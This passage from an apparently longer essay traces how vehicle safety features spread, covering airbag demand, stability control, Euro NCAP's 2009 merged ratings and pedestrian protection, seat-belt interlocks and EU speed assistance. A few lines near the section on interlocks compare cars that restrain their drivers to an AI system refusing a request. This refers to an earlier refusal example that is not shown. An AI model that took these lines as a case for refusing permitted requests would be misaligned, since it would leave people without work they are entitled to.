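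A government survey in early 1986 found that more than 90% of Americans had heard of airbags, but only a third would pay as much for one as for a radio and cassette player, which was roughly what the government thought an airbag should cost. Ford was charging considerably more, at $815. It temporarily cut the price to $295 in May 1987, and its chief executive wrote to every dealer, but by then fewer than 1,500 people had bought the option.

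### Why demand rose around 1990

In May 1988, Chrysler announced that it would make airbags standard equipment. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet (1988) reported that the company had begun with six lines of cars. Chrysler's chairman, Lee Iacocca, had been president of Ford in the 1970s and a bitter opponent of airbags. Chrysler joked about his reversal in its advertisements with the line "Who says you can't teach an old dog new tricks?" Stars and Stripes (1990) attributes his change of mind to growing demand and to cheaper, more reliable technology.

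Americans bought more than 500,000 new cars with driver's airbags in the 1989 model year and 2.3 million, or 27% of all new cars, in the 1990 model year. By the 1994 model year, 91% of passenger car models had driver's airbags.

The price of an airbag had come down, though not to the level that most people had said they would pay. The Christian Science Monitor's *Air Bag Numbers Balloon As Rules Tighten* quoted GM's president in 1989 as putting it at "more than $500", compared with early forecasts of at least $1,000. Insurers also helped. In April 1988 USAA, a large car insurer, offered customers $300 towards an optional airbag and 60% off part of their premium.

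Stories about survivors probably did more to spread airbags. On 12 March 1990, two Chryslers with airbags collided head-on in Culpeper, Virginia, and both drivers walked away, although only one had been wearing a seat belt. Chrysler built a television campaign around the crash. Helen Petrauskas, a Ford executive, thought that news reports like these created the demand for airbags, rather than any one company's efforts to sell them. *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life* (Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner, 2012) cites surveys in which the share of consumers who said they would pay an extra $500 for an airbag rose from 29% in 1990 to 44% in 1992.

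The statistics did not yet support the stories about airbags. In autumn 1988, government and insurance researchers both reported that airbags made no real difference to the cost of injury claims. Better data later showed that the driver's airbag saved lives, but fewer than regulators had assumed. On its own it cut drivers' deaths by 14%, while regulators had assumed 20 to 40% for people in the front seats when they wrote the 1984 rule. Buyers were right that airbags helped, but they were more enthusiastic than the evidence justified.

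Drivers who thought an airbag had saved them wrote to thank the manufacturer and told their friends, who were also car buyers. Features that protect outsiders are less likely to spread this way. A pedestrian saved by a soft bonnet probably never learns that the design helped him, and his friends couldn't protect themselves by buying a car with one.

Bundling also helped airbags spread. The airbag had failed as a separate option in ordinary Fords. By the 1990s, Rohlfs and colleagues found, models either had airbags as standard or didn't have them, so buyers who hadn't thought about airbags could get one with a car they liked. The researchers compared the prices of used cars made just before and just after each model got its airbag, and estimated that in 1991 a driver's airbag added between $2,000 and $8,000 to the price, in 2010 dollars. The premium then shrank by $300 to $1,100 a year and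 was negative by the early 2000s.

These estimates are imprecise, but the fall makes sense because the buyers who most wanted airbags got them first. Later buyers cared less or distrusted the technology, especially after news in 1996 and 1997 that airbags had killed children and short drivers. A sizeable share of buyers apparently would have paid to avoid airbags, so their presence in every new car doesn't prove that every buyer wanted them.

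### Would the market have done it anyway?

Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, argued that carmakers offered airbags because consumers would pay for them, and that consumers became more willing as they heard about real crashes from the media and friends. In their view the market had worked efficiently, which cast doubt on the value of safety regulation. Albaum replies that they ignore the 1980s, when government support and the prospect of a rule kept the airbag industry alive while almost nobody was buying. He acknowledges that he isn't neutral. He had been an officer of an insurer that supported airbag requirements and a board member of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which campaigned for airbags and supported his study.

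The dates fit part of each account. Dole's 1984 order began to apply with 1987 models, before the surge in demand, and covered every new car by the 1990 model year. But carmakers could satisfy it with automatic belts, which were cheaper, and at first most of them did. In March 1987 the government made airbags an easier choice by letting manufacturers fit one for the driver only, with an ordinary belt for the passenger, until 1993. Congress didn't require airbags specifically until 1991, and nearly all new cars had drivers' airbags by its deadline for them, the 1996 model year.

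So the specific mandate can't have started the boom in airbags, and mostly added them to the remaining cars that lacked them. The earlier order is harder to dismiss as a cause. Rohlfs and colleagues report that Chrysler called regulation the main reason for its decision, and it is hard to see why an industry that had sold a few hundred airbags to Tempo buyers would have redesigned millions of cars without the order. Customers' preferences, rather than the order, explain why airbags beat automatic belts so quickly once both were available.

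Europe had no airbag mandate, so it offers a partial test of whether buyers would want airbags without one. Car magazines there began reporting around 1990 that airbags could save even people who always wore belts, and by 1993 manufacturers in Germany, Britain and other northern countries were competing over them. In 1995, 40 to 50% of new European cars were expected to have a driver's airbag. Buyers there evidently didn't need a law, but they had evidence from the United States, where regulators had pushed for airbags.

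### Stability control, which nobody sees working

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid. A driver may not notice when it does this, and the news doesn't report skids that were prevented. People can see its benefits only by comparing the crash records of many cars with and without it.

Stability control first appeared on 1995 models. By 2004 it was standard on 23% of models and optional on another 14%, according to *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which studies insurance records and is an offshoot of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. HLDI had no data on how many buyers took the option. In 2004 the Insurance Institute reported that the system cut the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash by more than half, and it soon made the system a condition of its top safety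 award. In 2007 the government issued a rule requiring stability control on all new light vehicles from September 2011.

The four cases compare as follows:

| Feature | First sale | Share who chose it as an option | Mandate | When most new cars had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford's dashboard padding | 1956 models | 45% | 1968 | By 1968 |
| Seat belts | 1949 (Nash) | 11–14% of Ford buyers in 1956 | 1968 | By 1968 |
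| Driver's airbag | 1974 models (GM) | Under 1% on the Ford Tempo and Topaz | 1991 law, for 1996 cars | Between 1990 and 1994 |
| Stability control | 1995 models | No figure | 2011 | Between 2004 and 2011 |

Safety features designed to keep the buyer alive took from about ten to nearly twenty years after they were first sold to reach most new cars.

### Crash tests that buyers could compare

Car buyers can't crash-test cars themselves. Without published tests, a carmaker that spends money on a stronger body has trouble proving to customers that its cars are safer, and a rival can claim to be as safe. The US government began publishing crash results in 1979 under its New Car Assessment Programme (NCAP), and Euro NCAP, the European equivalent, followed in 1997.

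Cars became much better at protecting their occupants under the European tests. The European Transport Safety Council's *Boost the market for safer cars across the EU* (2009) reports that the average car got two stars out of five for occupant protection when testing began. In 2008, 90% of the tested new cars sold had four or five. The council estimates that better occupant protection prevented about 10,600 deaths over the decade. The ratings were not the only cause, since legal minimum standards also rose.

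Seat-belt reminders, the lights and chimes that prompt people to buckle up, show how carmakers respond to a scoring rule. Euro NCAP began giving bonus points for them in 2002, and those points could lift a car from four stars to five. The share of new cars with a reminder for the driver rose from 56% in 2005 to 70% in 2008. Only 13% had reminders on all seats, which earned the full bonus, so manufacturers often seem to have done only what they needed for the stars.

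There is less evidence that buyers themselves respond. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, writes in The Regulatory Review's *New Technology Requires New Regulatory Ambitions* that the Insurance Institute's tests turned safety from a burden into a competitive advantage, because informed consumers demanded safer cars. He doesn't measure the effect. ETSC's figures show that buyers in different countries chose quite differently, even with access to the same star ratings. In Sweden, Ireland and Norway, more than 60% of new cars had five stars, against 53% across the EU, while Romanians, Italians and Bulgarians bought more three-star cars than most. ETSC points to differences in income, taxes, the models on sale and preferred car size. Many buyers presumably chose a size and price before they looked at the ratings, if they looked at them at all.

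Safety ratings can work even when most buyers ignore them. A manufacturer that fears losing even a few sales to a rival with a five-star rating may redesign its car, which benefits everyone who buys it, including people who have never heard of Euro NCAP. Euro NCAP ratings for pedestrian protection improved much more slowly than those for occupant protection, which suggests that ratings have more effect when they measure the buyer's own safety.

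### Three decades to reach the road

A safety feature can be standard on every new car for years before most cars on the road have it. *New safety tech takes decades to hit entire car market* (2012) reports a calculation by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) for the United States. With some 240 million registered vehicles and about 10 million new cars a year, replacing them all would take at least 24 years, even if the feature were standard from its first day. A feature usually takes 30 years or more to reach 95% of vehicles, because new features tend to start as expensive options on luxury cars.

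In 1995 almost every new car had a driver airbag, but in the middle of that year only 27% of the passenger vehicles on American roads did. Automotive Fleet reports estimates from the Highway Loss Data Institute that side airbags took 10 years to become available on a quarter of vehicles and five more to reach half, while stability control took 16 years to reach a quarter. Better designs spread just as slowly. Automotive Fleet also reports that 23 years after the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced one of its frontal crash tests, only 64% of American vehicles had a good rating in it.

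HLDI once expected stability control to take 34 years to reach 95% of vehicles. In 2024 it forecast that this would happen in 2034, 39 years after the first models with the feature. The mandate will be 23 years old by then, but it applied only to new vehicles, and Americans keep their old ones for a long time.

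## What made carmakers protect pedestrians?

Airbags had grateful drivers to recommend them, but soft bonnets, which protect pedestrians, did not. The pedestrian ratings that Euro NCAP had published since 1997 lagged behind its ratings for occupants. In 2009 Euro NCAP changed how it awarded stars but left the pedestrian test much as it was. This is the car industry's closest thing to a natural experiment, where a change that researchers didn't plan lets them compare what people did before and after. The comparison is messy because pedestrian safety laws arrived in the same years.

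### How to crash-test a bonnet

Testers mark points across the front of a stationary car and fire dummy heads and legs at them, to imitate a car hitting a pedestrian from the side at 40 km/h (25 mph). Sensors record the head's deceleration, and a formula turns it into a number called the head injury criterion. The formula raises the deceleration to the power of 2.5, so giving the head a little more room to slow down can improve the result a lot. The dummy legs measure how far the shin bends and the knee ligaments stretch.

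The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, has adopted most of this method. According to NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice Crashworthiness Pedestrian Protection* (2024), a point on the bonnet earns full marks if the head injury criterion is below 650 and none if it is above 1,700. The maximum score is 36. In Euro NCAP's 2009 scheme, 24 of those points came from the head tests and six from each of the two leg tests.

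Carmakers can score well without much expensive engineering. *Trends in Pedestrian Protection for Vehicles Rated by Australasian NCAP* (Paine et al., 2019) lists changes such as moving the bonnet latch back, lowering the stiff parts under the bonnet, fitting plastic headlamps that break away and putting foam behind the bumper. It cites British research from 2006 that put the cost of meeting the United Nations' pedestrian rule at 27 euros for a small family car and 47 euros for a large SUV. Later test results suggested that executive and sports cars could pass without the costly pop-up bonnets they had seemed likely to need. So protecting pedestrians cost about as much as the $50 feature that the buyer in the invented example turned down.

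### Twelve years of separate stars

Until 2009, Euro NCAP gave each car separate star ratings for protecting adult occupants and pedestrians, so buyers who cared about pedestrians could look up both. Just Auto reported that, a decade after the programme began, 97% of the 34 models tested in one year had four or five stars for adult occupants, but none had the maximum four stars for pedestrians. Carsales' *Euro NCAP retains five-star scoring* (2008) gave 97% as the share with five stars, but Euro NCAP's figure covered four and five stars together.

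The next year's cars were little better. The Auto Channel's *New Rating System To Address Low Pedestrian Scores* (2008) lists five cars that Euro NCAP had just tested, from a tiny Daihatsu to a large Mercedes. Four of them had five stars for protecting adult occupants, but none had more than two for protecting pedestrians.

According to What Car?'s *Euro NCAP changes crash ratings* (2008), Euro NCAP was concerned that many manufacturers aimed for high adult scores to attract buyers and skimped on other kinds of safety. A dealer could truthfully advertise a car as five-star however poorly it protected pedestrians. This doesn't show whether buyers saw the pedestrian stars and didn't care, or never saw them. At least one carmaker did publicise them. In November 2008, Honda (2008) announced that its new Accord was the first large family car to get three stars for pedestrians, alongside its five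 stars for adults.

### One set of stars for everybody

In *The Changing Outlook of Euro NCAP* (2008), Euro NCAP's secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, wrote that success in protecting adults was hiding from consumers the slower progress in other areas. From February 2009, Euro NCAP gave each car a single star rating based on a weighted average of four scores: 50% for adult occupants, 20% for child occupants, 20% for pedestrians and 10% for "safety assist" features such as stability control.

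Euro NCAP set a minimum for each of its four scores as well as for their weighted average. Without the separate minimums, carmakers could have left bonnets hard and made up for a weak pedestrian score with a strong adult one. Suppose a car scored 90% for adults, 80% for children, 20% for pedestrians and 80% for safety assist. Its weighted average would be 45 + 16 + 4 + 8 = 73%, above the 70% required for five stars in 2009. But five stars also required at least 25% for pedestrians, so the car would get four. By 2012, when the minimums had risen, it would get two.

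Van Ratingen wanted to raise the standard in steps, because he feared that too sudden a change would confuse consumers and put manufacturers off. He also calculated what would happen to recent cars if nobody redesigned them:

| | 2009 | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian score needed for five stars | 25% (9 points) | 40% (14.4 points) | 60% (21.6 points) |
| Cars keeping five stars, out of 60 with five for adults | 18 | 4 | 0 |

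Pedestrian scores were only one reason cars would lose stars, because the new scheme also counted whiplash protection and required stability control. Van Ratingen had to guess how many cars had stability control. Still, manufacturers could see that all their five-star cars would lose a star within four years unless they changed something.

The requirements were lenient in the first year. In *Five-star ratings all round in latest Euro NCAP safety results*, Wilkins (2009) reported that, by August 2009, seven of the latest eight cars had five stars. The eighth missed out because too few versions of it had stability control. Wilkins asked whether the high ratings reflected grade inflation.

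Euro NCAP (2010) listed scores for 48 cars in its review of the year. All scored at least 25% for pedestrian protection, 34 already met the 40% that five stars would require in 2010, and eight scored 60% or more. The lowest score, 26%, was still enough for five stars in 2009. It went to the Volvo C30, made by a company famous for protecting the people inside its cars.

About a third of the 48 cars would have earned three or more pedestrian stars under the old system, compared with barely a quarter of the cars tested in 2008. The new rating can't have caused much of this modest improvement, because carmakers take years to design a car and some of the 48, such as the Honda Civic, had been on sale since well before the change. Any larger effect would have to show up later.

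### What happened to the scores

The longest record comes from ANCAP, the Australasian counterpart of Euro NCAP, which uses the same kind of test and takes about half of its ratings from European results. Paine and colleagues found that its average pedestrian score rose from 7.5 points out of 36 in 2001 to 25 in 2017. The tests became harder during that time, especially in 2010, so the cars probably improved by more than the scores did. But many of the early ratings were for European models that counted as luxury cars in Australia, and the averages aren't weighted by sales.

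Paine and colleagues took both figures from a straight line fitted to the yearly results. Because the line rises at a constant rate, it can't show whether carmakers improved faster after 2009. It implies an average of about 16 points by that year, so roughly half of the improvement could have happened while pedestrian stars were still separate. This weakens the simplest account, that carmakers ignored pedestrians until the ratings merged.

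Individual models changed much more abruptly. *Correlation between pedestrian injury severity in real-life crashes and Euro NCAP* (Pastor, 2013) lists the scores of 203 cars. The 2004 BMW 5 Series had 2 points, and its 2010 successor had 28. The Kia Sorento went from 3 to 16 between its 2003 and 2009 versions. But the Citroën C4 fell from 22 to 15 between 2004 and 2010, perhaps because the test got harder. The Citroën C6 had already scored 28 in 2005, so carmakers knew how to make cars safer for pedestrians well before most of them did it.

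Testers for ANCAP also noticed that many manufacturers appointed engineers who specialised in pedestrian protection, and that these engineers often came to watch the tests. Some companies also found ways to earn points without protecting anybody. Euro NCAP located the corners of a bumper by laying a flat plane against it at a 60-degree angle. NHTSA found that manufacturers had moulded small bulges into the lower bumper that touched this plane early. In some cars, this reduced the tested area to as little as 40% of the car's width, even though a pedestrian's leg can hit any part of the bumper.

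### How many injuries did better scores prevent?

Paine and colleagues give two different answers. In their abstract, the improvement of 17.5 points goes with a 21% lower risk of serious injury to a pedestrian whom a car hits. In their conclusion, the figure is 29%. They don't explain the difference, but their sources suggest where it came from. They converted five studies to a common measure, the fall in serious injuries for every 10 points:

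| Evidence | Fall per 10 points |
|---|---|
| Forecast of the effect of the UN rule in Europe | At least 12% |
| 609 crashes in Sweden | 22% |
| 7,576 crashes in Germany | 9.4% |
| Police records from Australia and New Zealand | 15% |
| 1,118 crashes in South Australia | About 24% |

The average is roughly 16%. Multiplying by 1.75, because the scores rose by 17.5 points, gives the 29% in the conclusion. Multiplying the 12% forecast by 1.75 gives exactly the 21% in the abstract. The likeliest explanation is that the abstract kept a figure from an earlier draft that relied on the forecast alone. (An older European forecast that Paine and colleagues also cite happens to be 21% as well, so the figure could have come from there.)

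The true effect may be smaller than either number. The two Australasian studies compared older cars with newer ones, which differ in many ways besides their pedestrian scores. Most Australian states also cut the speed limit on residential streets from 60 to 50 km/h in 2003, and slower crashes do less damage regardless of the car's design. Pastor's German study matched thousands of crashes to the score of the car involved and accounted for darkness and engine size. It found the weakest effect on serious injuries, which implies that the 17.5 points would reduce them by about 16%.

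Pastor found a stronger effect on deaths. When a car with 22 points hit a pedestrian in a town in daylight, the risk of death was 0.37%, compared with 0.58% for a car with 5 points. But these figures exclude country roads, where cars go too fast for a soft bonnet to help much, and pedestrians aged 65 and over, who made up more than half of those killed. Pastor estimated that if every car in Germany had 22 points, 6% fewer pedestrians would die in collisions with cars and 9% fewer would be seriously injured. That is still a good result for pedestrians at a few dozen euros a car.

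### Buyers who only asked for five stars

A merged rating also changes what large buyers are asking for. In 2008, a company's requirement of five stars for adult occupants did nothing for pedestrians. If the company still required five stars after the ratings were merged, it was also requiring a minimum level of pedestrian protection, whether or not it meant to.

ANCAP introduced its own pedestrian minimum in 2012. That year the mining company BHP began requiring five stars for the light vehicles it bought and those contractors used on its sites. BHP presumably wanted mainly to protect its workers, but Paine and colleagues think the rule probably improved pedestrian protection in the kinds of vehicle that mining companies buy. They name fleet demand as one likely reason for the rise in scores.

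However, BHP's rule was weaker for pedestrians than it sounds. At first a car needed only 9.5 of the 36 pedestrian points to get five stars, and from 2014 it needed 18.5. Manufacturers had argued that tall vehicles were hard to make safe for pedestrians, so ANCAP exempted some SUVs, pickups and vans from the 18.5-point requirement until 2017. Mines use a lot of these vehicles. The Ford Ranger, a pickup designed in Australia, had already cast doubt on the manufacturers' argument in 2011, when it got five stars from Euro NCAP with 81% for pedestrian protection. According to Paine and colleagues, no vehicle had scored higher.

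Governments used their own purchases and taxes in a similar way. Euro NCAP's slides on promoting safer cars cited Denmark's tax incentive and the Swedish government's vehicle purchasing policy as examples for other countries to follow. Sweden had the highest share of new cars with five stars for occupants in 2008. In a comment published by ETSC, van Ratingen credited this to the Swedish road administration's commitment to the ratings and to the safety tradition of Volvo and Saab. Euro NCAP merged its ratings in 2009, so Sweden's lead in 2008 is evidence about protecting occupants. Nobody seems to have measured how much fleet rules or tax breaks raised pedestrian scores, and they can't have raised them much before 2009 if they rewarded only the stars for adult occupants.

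### Was it the ratings or the law?

The main difficulty with crediting Euro NCAP is that governments were acting at the same time:

| Year | Ratings | Law |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Euro NCAP publishes separate pedestrian stars | |
| 2005 | | EU and Japan require pedestrian tests for new models |
| 2009 | Euro NCAP requires 25% for five stars | UN publishes its pedestrian rule, and Europe adopts it |
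| 2010 | Requirement rises to 40% | |
| 2012 | Requirement rises to 60%, and ANCAP adds a minimum | |

Pastor tried to separate the effect of the EU law from that of Euro NCAP scores. He used approval numbers to identify German cars that complied with the first stage of the law, which applied to new models from October 2005. Higher Euro NCAP scores were associated with less severe injuries, but he found no significant effect of complying with the law.

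The ratings' apparent advantage may partly reflect the effects of the law. If the law made a carmaker soften a bonnet, the car's score would also rise, and Pastor's analysis would attribute the benefit to the score. He found that cars with equal scores were about equally dangerous whether or not they complied with the law, but he warned that the effects of the law and the ratings are difficult to distinguish.

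Australia also helps separate the effect of the law from that of the star ratings. Its government considered adopting the UN rule but decided against it in 2011. It later signed UN Regulation 127, the version of the rule that countries can write into their own law, but still wasn't enforcing it in 2018. Australian pedestrian scores kept rising anyway. Paine and colleagues quote an earlier judgement that, without a law, including pedestrians in the star rating was by far the most important reason manufacturers considered people outside the car.

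But most cars on sale in Australia come from abroad, and carmakers had usually designed them to satisfy the law in Europe or Japan. Australia therefore got much of the benefit of a rule it didn't enforce. However, some models had a pop-up bonnet as standard in Europe or Japan but not in Australia, and some Australian drivers bolt steel bars to the front of their vehicles.

Paine and colleagues make a better argument by comparing cars' scores with what the law requires. A car that only just passes the UN rule would score about 18 points. The average score rose from 18 in 2011 to 25 in 2017, although no law required manufacturers to go beyond 18. They therefore attribute most of the improvement after 2011 to the ratings.

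The argument is sound for any single car but less so for an average. Suppose half of all models score 11 and half score 25, for an average of 18. If a law lifts the weaker half to 18 and the rest don't change, the average rises to 21.5. The law could therefore have caused part of the rise from 18 to 25, but not all of it, because an average of 25 means that many cars scored well above what the law required. For the earlier rise from 7.5 to 18, we can't determine from these data how much each contributed.

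Some evidence suggests that laws work on their own. Frazier and Flanders (2025), in *Review of Literature Addressing Effects of Pedestrian Safety-Related Test Requirements*, describe a Japanese study of injuries from 1999 to 2009. It suggested that Japan's 2005 rule on head protection reduced injuries from minivans and light cargo vans, but it found no such effect for saloons or small passenger cars. Frazier and Flanders found few studies of what pedestrian tests achieve on real roads, but most of them reported improvements.

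### Cars that nobody was scoring

For most of this period, the United States had neither a pedestrian rating nor a pedestrian law. Comparing its cars with Europe's can't separate the effect of a rating from that of a law, but it suggests what carmakers do without either. Safe Home Alabama (2019) summarises a study in which NHTSA put nine American vehicles, from ordinary cars to pickups, through the European tests. Every model that was also sold in Europe did better than every model made for the American market.

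NHTSA tested only nine vehicles, so the gap could partly reflect which ones it chose. The pickup and the large SUV did worst in the upper-leg tests, and some of the tests are harder for larger vehicles. But NHTSA also compared American and European versions of the same models, and the American versions did clearly worse in the lower-leg tests. One likely reason is an American rule that a car's bumper must survive minor knocks without damage. A stiff bumper saves the owner repair bills but is harder on a pedestrian's knee than a softer one, and the United States had no rule protecting the pedestrian.

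American pedestrian deaths rose 51% from 2001 to 2021, from 4,901 to 7,388, while deaths of people in passenger vehicles fell by 18%. In Germany, the number of pedestrians killed by cars fell by 40% in the decade after 2001. Euro NCAP's effect on bonnets and bumpers can explain only a small part of this difference, if Pastor is right that good scores on every German car would prevent 6% of deaths. Speed, street design, the size of vehicles and how much people walk at night could all matter more.

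### The American rating arrives

NHTSA proposed adding pedestrian tests to its ratings in 2015. By 2020, when GAO, the US government's auditors, examined its work on pedestrian safety, NHTSA still hadn't decided whether to add them. Congress ordered it in 2021 to add information about protecting people outside the car, and in November 2024 NHTSA adopted most of Euro NCAP's method, starting with 2026 models. Two months earlier, it had also proposed a mandatory standard for protecting pedestrians' heads (NHTSA, 2024).

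NHTSA then delayed the rating by a year. Its *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) explains that a carmakers' association had asked for a delay because NHTSA hadn't yet published its test procedures and companies had no time to redesign their vehicles. NHTSA agreed that these complaints were reasonable. National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program* criticized the delay, complaining that nearly all manufacturers already earned four or five stars, which made the rating a "participation trophy". Euro NCAP had faced much the same problem in 2008.

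The first results came out on 18 September 2026. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, 102 models from 10 manufacturers met the standard. A car needs 21.6 out of 36 points to pass. This is 60%, the same share that Euro NCAP required for five stars from 2012, although the two programmes divide the points differently. Manufacturers submit their own test data, and NHTSA checks a selection of vehicles.

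For now, the result doesn't affect a car's star rating. A yellow box on the car's ratings page shows whether it passed, failed, is awaiting a result or has no data. Europe had a similar arrangement before 2009, but the yellow box doesn't let buyers tell a car that barely passed from an excellent one. Even the carmakers' association objected that a simple pass gives companies no reason to improve further. NHTSA says it will eventually replace the pass mark with a comparative rating. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (2026) already requires pedestrian protection for its main award, but the requirement covers automatic braking rather than soft bonnets.

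NHTSA expects a pass mark for pedestrian protection to work because its earlier pass marks did. When it began giving a tick for forward collision warning in 2011, about 6% of vehicles had a system good enough to earn one. By 2023, 92% did. But forward collision warning protects the driver, so buyers had their own reason to want it. A tick for a soft bonnet is more like the three stars the Honda Accord earned for pedestrian protection in 2008, and few carmakers were competing for those stars.

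The new rating may also have little effect on the vehicles that need it most. The three best-selling models in the United States in 2022 were all pickups that neither Euro NCAP nor its Japanese counterpart had tested. NHTSA proposed giving no points for the lower leg to vehicles with very high bumpers, because its dummy leg doesn't move like a human one when such a bumper hits it. Honda objected that these vehicles would then need nearly perfect marks on everything else, so their makers would give up on protecting pedestrians. NHTSA later cut the lower leg's share of the points from 37.5% to 25%, and a vehicle that gets none of those points now needs 80% of the rest. A manufacturer that doubts its pickup can reach 80% doesn't have to submit data, and the yellow box will then read "not submitted".

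## Do drivers accept cars that restrain them?

A car that won't start until the driver buckles up, or won't go faster than the speed limit, gets in the driver's way more than a soft bonnet does, so it is closer to an AI system that refuses a request. These restraints should be easier to accept than the refused boiler letter, since most of them also protect the driver. Even so, Americans disliked cars that wouldn't start until they buckled up so much that Congress stopped regulators from requiring them.

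### The car that wouldn't start

In the early 1970s, American cars had seat belts that few people wore. NHTSA wanted airbags or other automatic protection, but these were delayed. From January 1972 it let carmakers instead fit a light and buzzer that went off for at least a minute if someone in the front was unbelted. Drivers silenced the buzzer by leaving the belt fastened behind the seat, or by tying a knot in it so it stayed pulled out.

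The next device, an ignition interlock, was harder to fool. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), NHTSA required it from 15 August 1973 in all new cars without automatic protection. The engine would start only if sensors detected that somebody had sat down and then either fastened the belt or pulled it out by more than four inches.

NHTSA had done little testing. In a rental-car study it funded, drivers wore seat belts on 56% of trips with an interlock, about 50% with only a buzzer and light, and 23% with neither. The difference between the interlock and the buzzer was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

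Many owners disabled or bypassed their seat belt interlocks. *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975) reports observations of belt use in 19 cities and telephone interviews with 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars. A third of the drivers said that someone had disabled their interlock, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13% got around it, for example by buckling the belt behind their backs or starting the engine without sitting down. Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative campaigner, admitted in print that she had bypassed hers. She complained that the law prevented the dealer from doing it for her.

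The drivers who defeated the interlock most often complained that the belt was uncomfortable, inconvenient or unnecessary on short trips. Of all the drivers, 19% reported a malfunction, most commonly that the car wouldn't start even after they had buckled up, and about half of those drivers were still driving with the fault. Overall, 59% had an unfavourable impression of the interlock and 36% a favourable one.

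Despite all this, the interlock increased belt use. In February 1974, 64% of people in the front seats of 1974 cars wore both lap and shoulder belts, compared with 3% in 1973 cars. *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1976) found that by June 1975 the share in 1974 cars had fallen to 35%. Some of the gap between the two model years was due to a new one-piece belt, which made it hard to wear the lap belt without the shoulder belt. But a gap remained in June 1975 even when counting everyone who wore at least a lap belt, with 43% doing so in 1974 cars and 20% in 1973 cars.

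In October 1974, fourteen months after the requirement began, Congress nevertheless prohibited NHTSA from requiring either an interlock or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. By one account, Congress had received more letters complaining about the interlock than about President Nixon's dismissal of the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The ban was still in force in 1999, when NHTSA turned down a petition for better belt reminders because it had no authority to require a longer sound. Ford then voluntarily fitted a more persistent chime.

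### A buzzer that did better than a refusal

The change in the law produced an accidental experiment. Some 1975 cars left the factory with an interlock, and later ones had only the weak eight-second warning. For a short time in between, carmakers disconnected the interlock but left a light and buzzer that continued until the driver buckled up. Westefeld and Phillips asked owners which system their car had come with:

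| System in the new car | Usually wore at least a lap belt | System since disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | 50% | 36% |
| Continuous light and buzzer | 70% | 20% |
| Light and buzzer for 4 to 8 seconds | 33% | 4% |
| No working system | 24% | |

More drivers wore seat belts with the continuous buzzer, which annoyed them but let them drive unbelted, than with the interlock, which kept the car from starting. This is probably because more owners left the buzzer connected, though they fooled it slightly more often (16%, against 12% for the interlock). The eight-second warning was nearly useless, although hardly anyone disabled it.

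These figures need some caution because only 326 owners had the continuous buzzer, the systems weren't assigned at random, and owners may have misremembered what their car came with. But observers had seen 137 of these drivers on the road, and 65% of them were wearing belts, so the owners answered at least roughly honestly.

The Transportation Research Board says the seat belt interlock failed because it was intrusive and introduced hastily, when belts were uncomfortable and much of the public doubted that they helped. A driver couldn't move the car even a few feet without buckling up. Later state laws also required people to wear belts, but police can't enforce them every time someone moves a car.

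### A speed limit that drivers can switch off

The European Union has required intelligent speed assistance (ISA) on new models since July 2022 and on all new cars since July 2024, and has let drivers override it from the start. ISA finds the local speed limit using digital maps, cameras that read road signs, or both, and reacts when the car exceeds it. Carmakers can choose a sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, or a system that cuts engine power. According to ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, the driver must be able to override every type. In cars that cut engine power, drivers do this by pressing harder on the accelerator.

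Drivers can also turn off intelligent speed assistance (ISA), because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires an off switch. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires the system to come back on each time the driver starts the car, so a driver who dislikes ISA has to turn it off on every trip. Switching it back on can't take more steps than switching it off. The same rules stop the system from storing or transmitting records of individual speeding incidents, except where ISA itself or another vehicle law needs them.

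The off switch matters because ISA makes mistakes. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports on three cars that Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, drove on public roads. The worst car showed the correct limit for 91.3% of the distance, but the errors were concentrated where the limit changed, and it got only 74.3% of those changes right. The best car got 90.3% of them right. All three sometimes displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, such as 5 or 100 mph. EU approval tests measure accuracy over distance, so a car can pass while showing its driver the wrong limit at about a quarter of changes.

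### What drivers say about speed limits in cars, and what they do

In surveys, people are fairly open to intelligent speed assistance (ISA). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) asked 1,802 American drivers about one of three versions each (*Most drivers would be OK with anti-speeding tech in vehicles, survey shows*, 2024). Of those asked about each version, 64% found a warning acceptable, 50% a stiffer accelerator and 52% a car that restricted its own acceleration. About half of those asked about either of the two stronger versions said they would often override it.

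Among drivers asked about the warning, 65% said they would want ISA in their next car if most other vehicles had it. About half of those asked about the stronger versions said the same. These drivers are much like the man in the table, who does better when everyone has the feature, although their reason may be embarrassment. Earlier research found that people who drive slowly worry about irritating the drivers behind them. In Britain, the road safety charity Brake found in March 2025 that two-thirds of drivers thought ISA, automatic braking and drowsiness detection should be mandatory.

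Drivers use ISA much less than these answers suggest. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, had observers check the settings of cars brought in for servicing around Washington, DC, in 2023. All the systems they checked kept the driver's last setting, so a speed warning turned off in the settings menu stayed off on the next trip. Of 1,214 cars with a speed warning, 70% had the visual warning on. Among those that could also give an audible warning, only 14% had it on.

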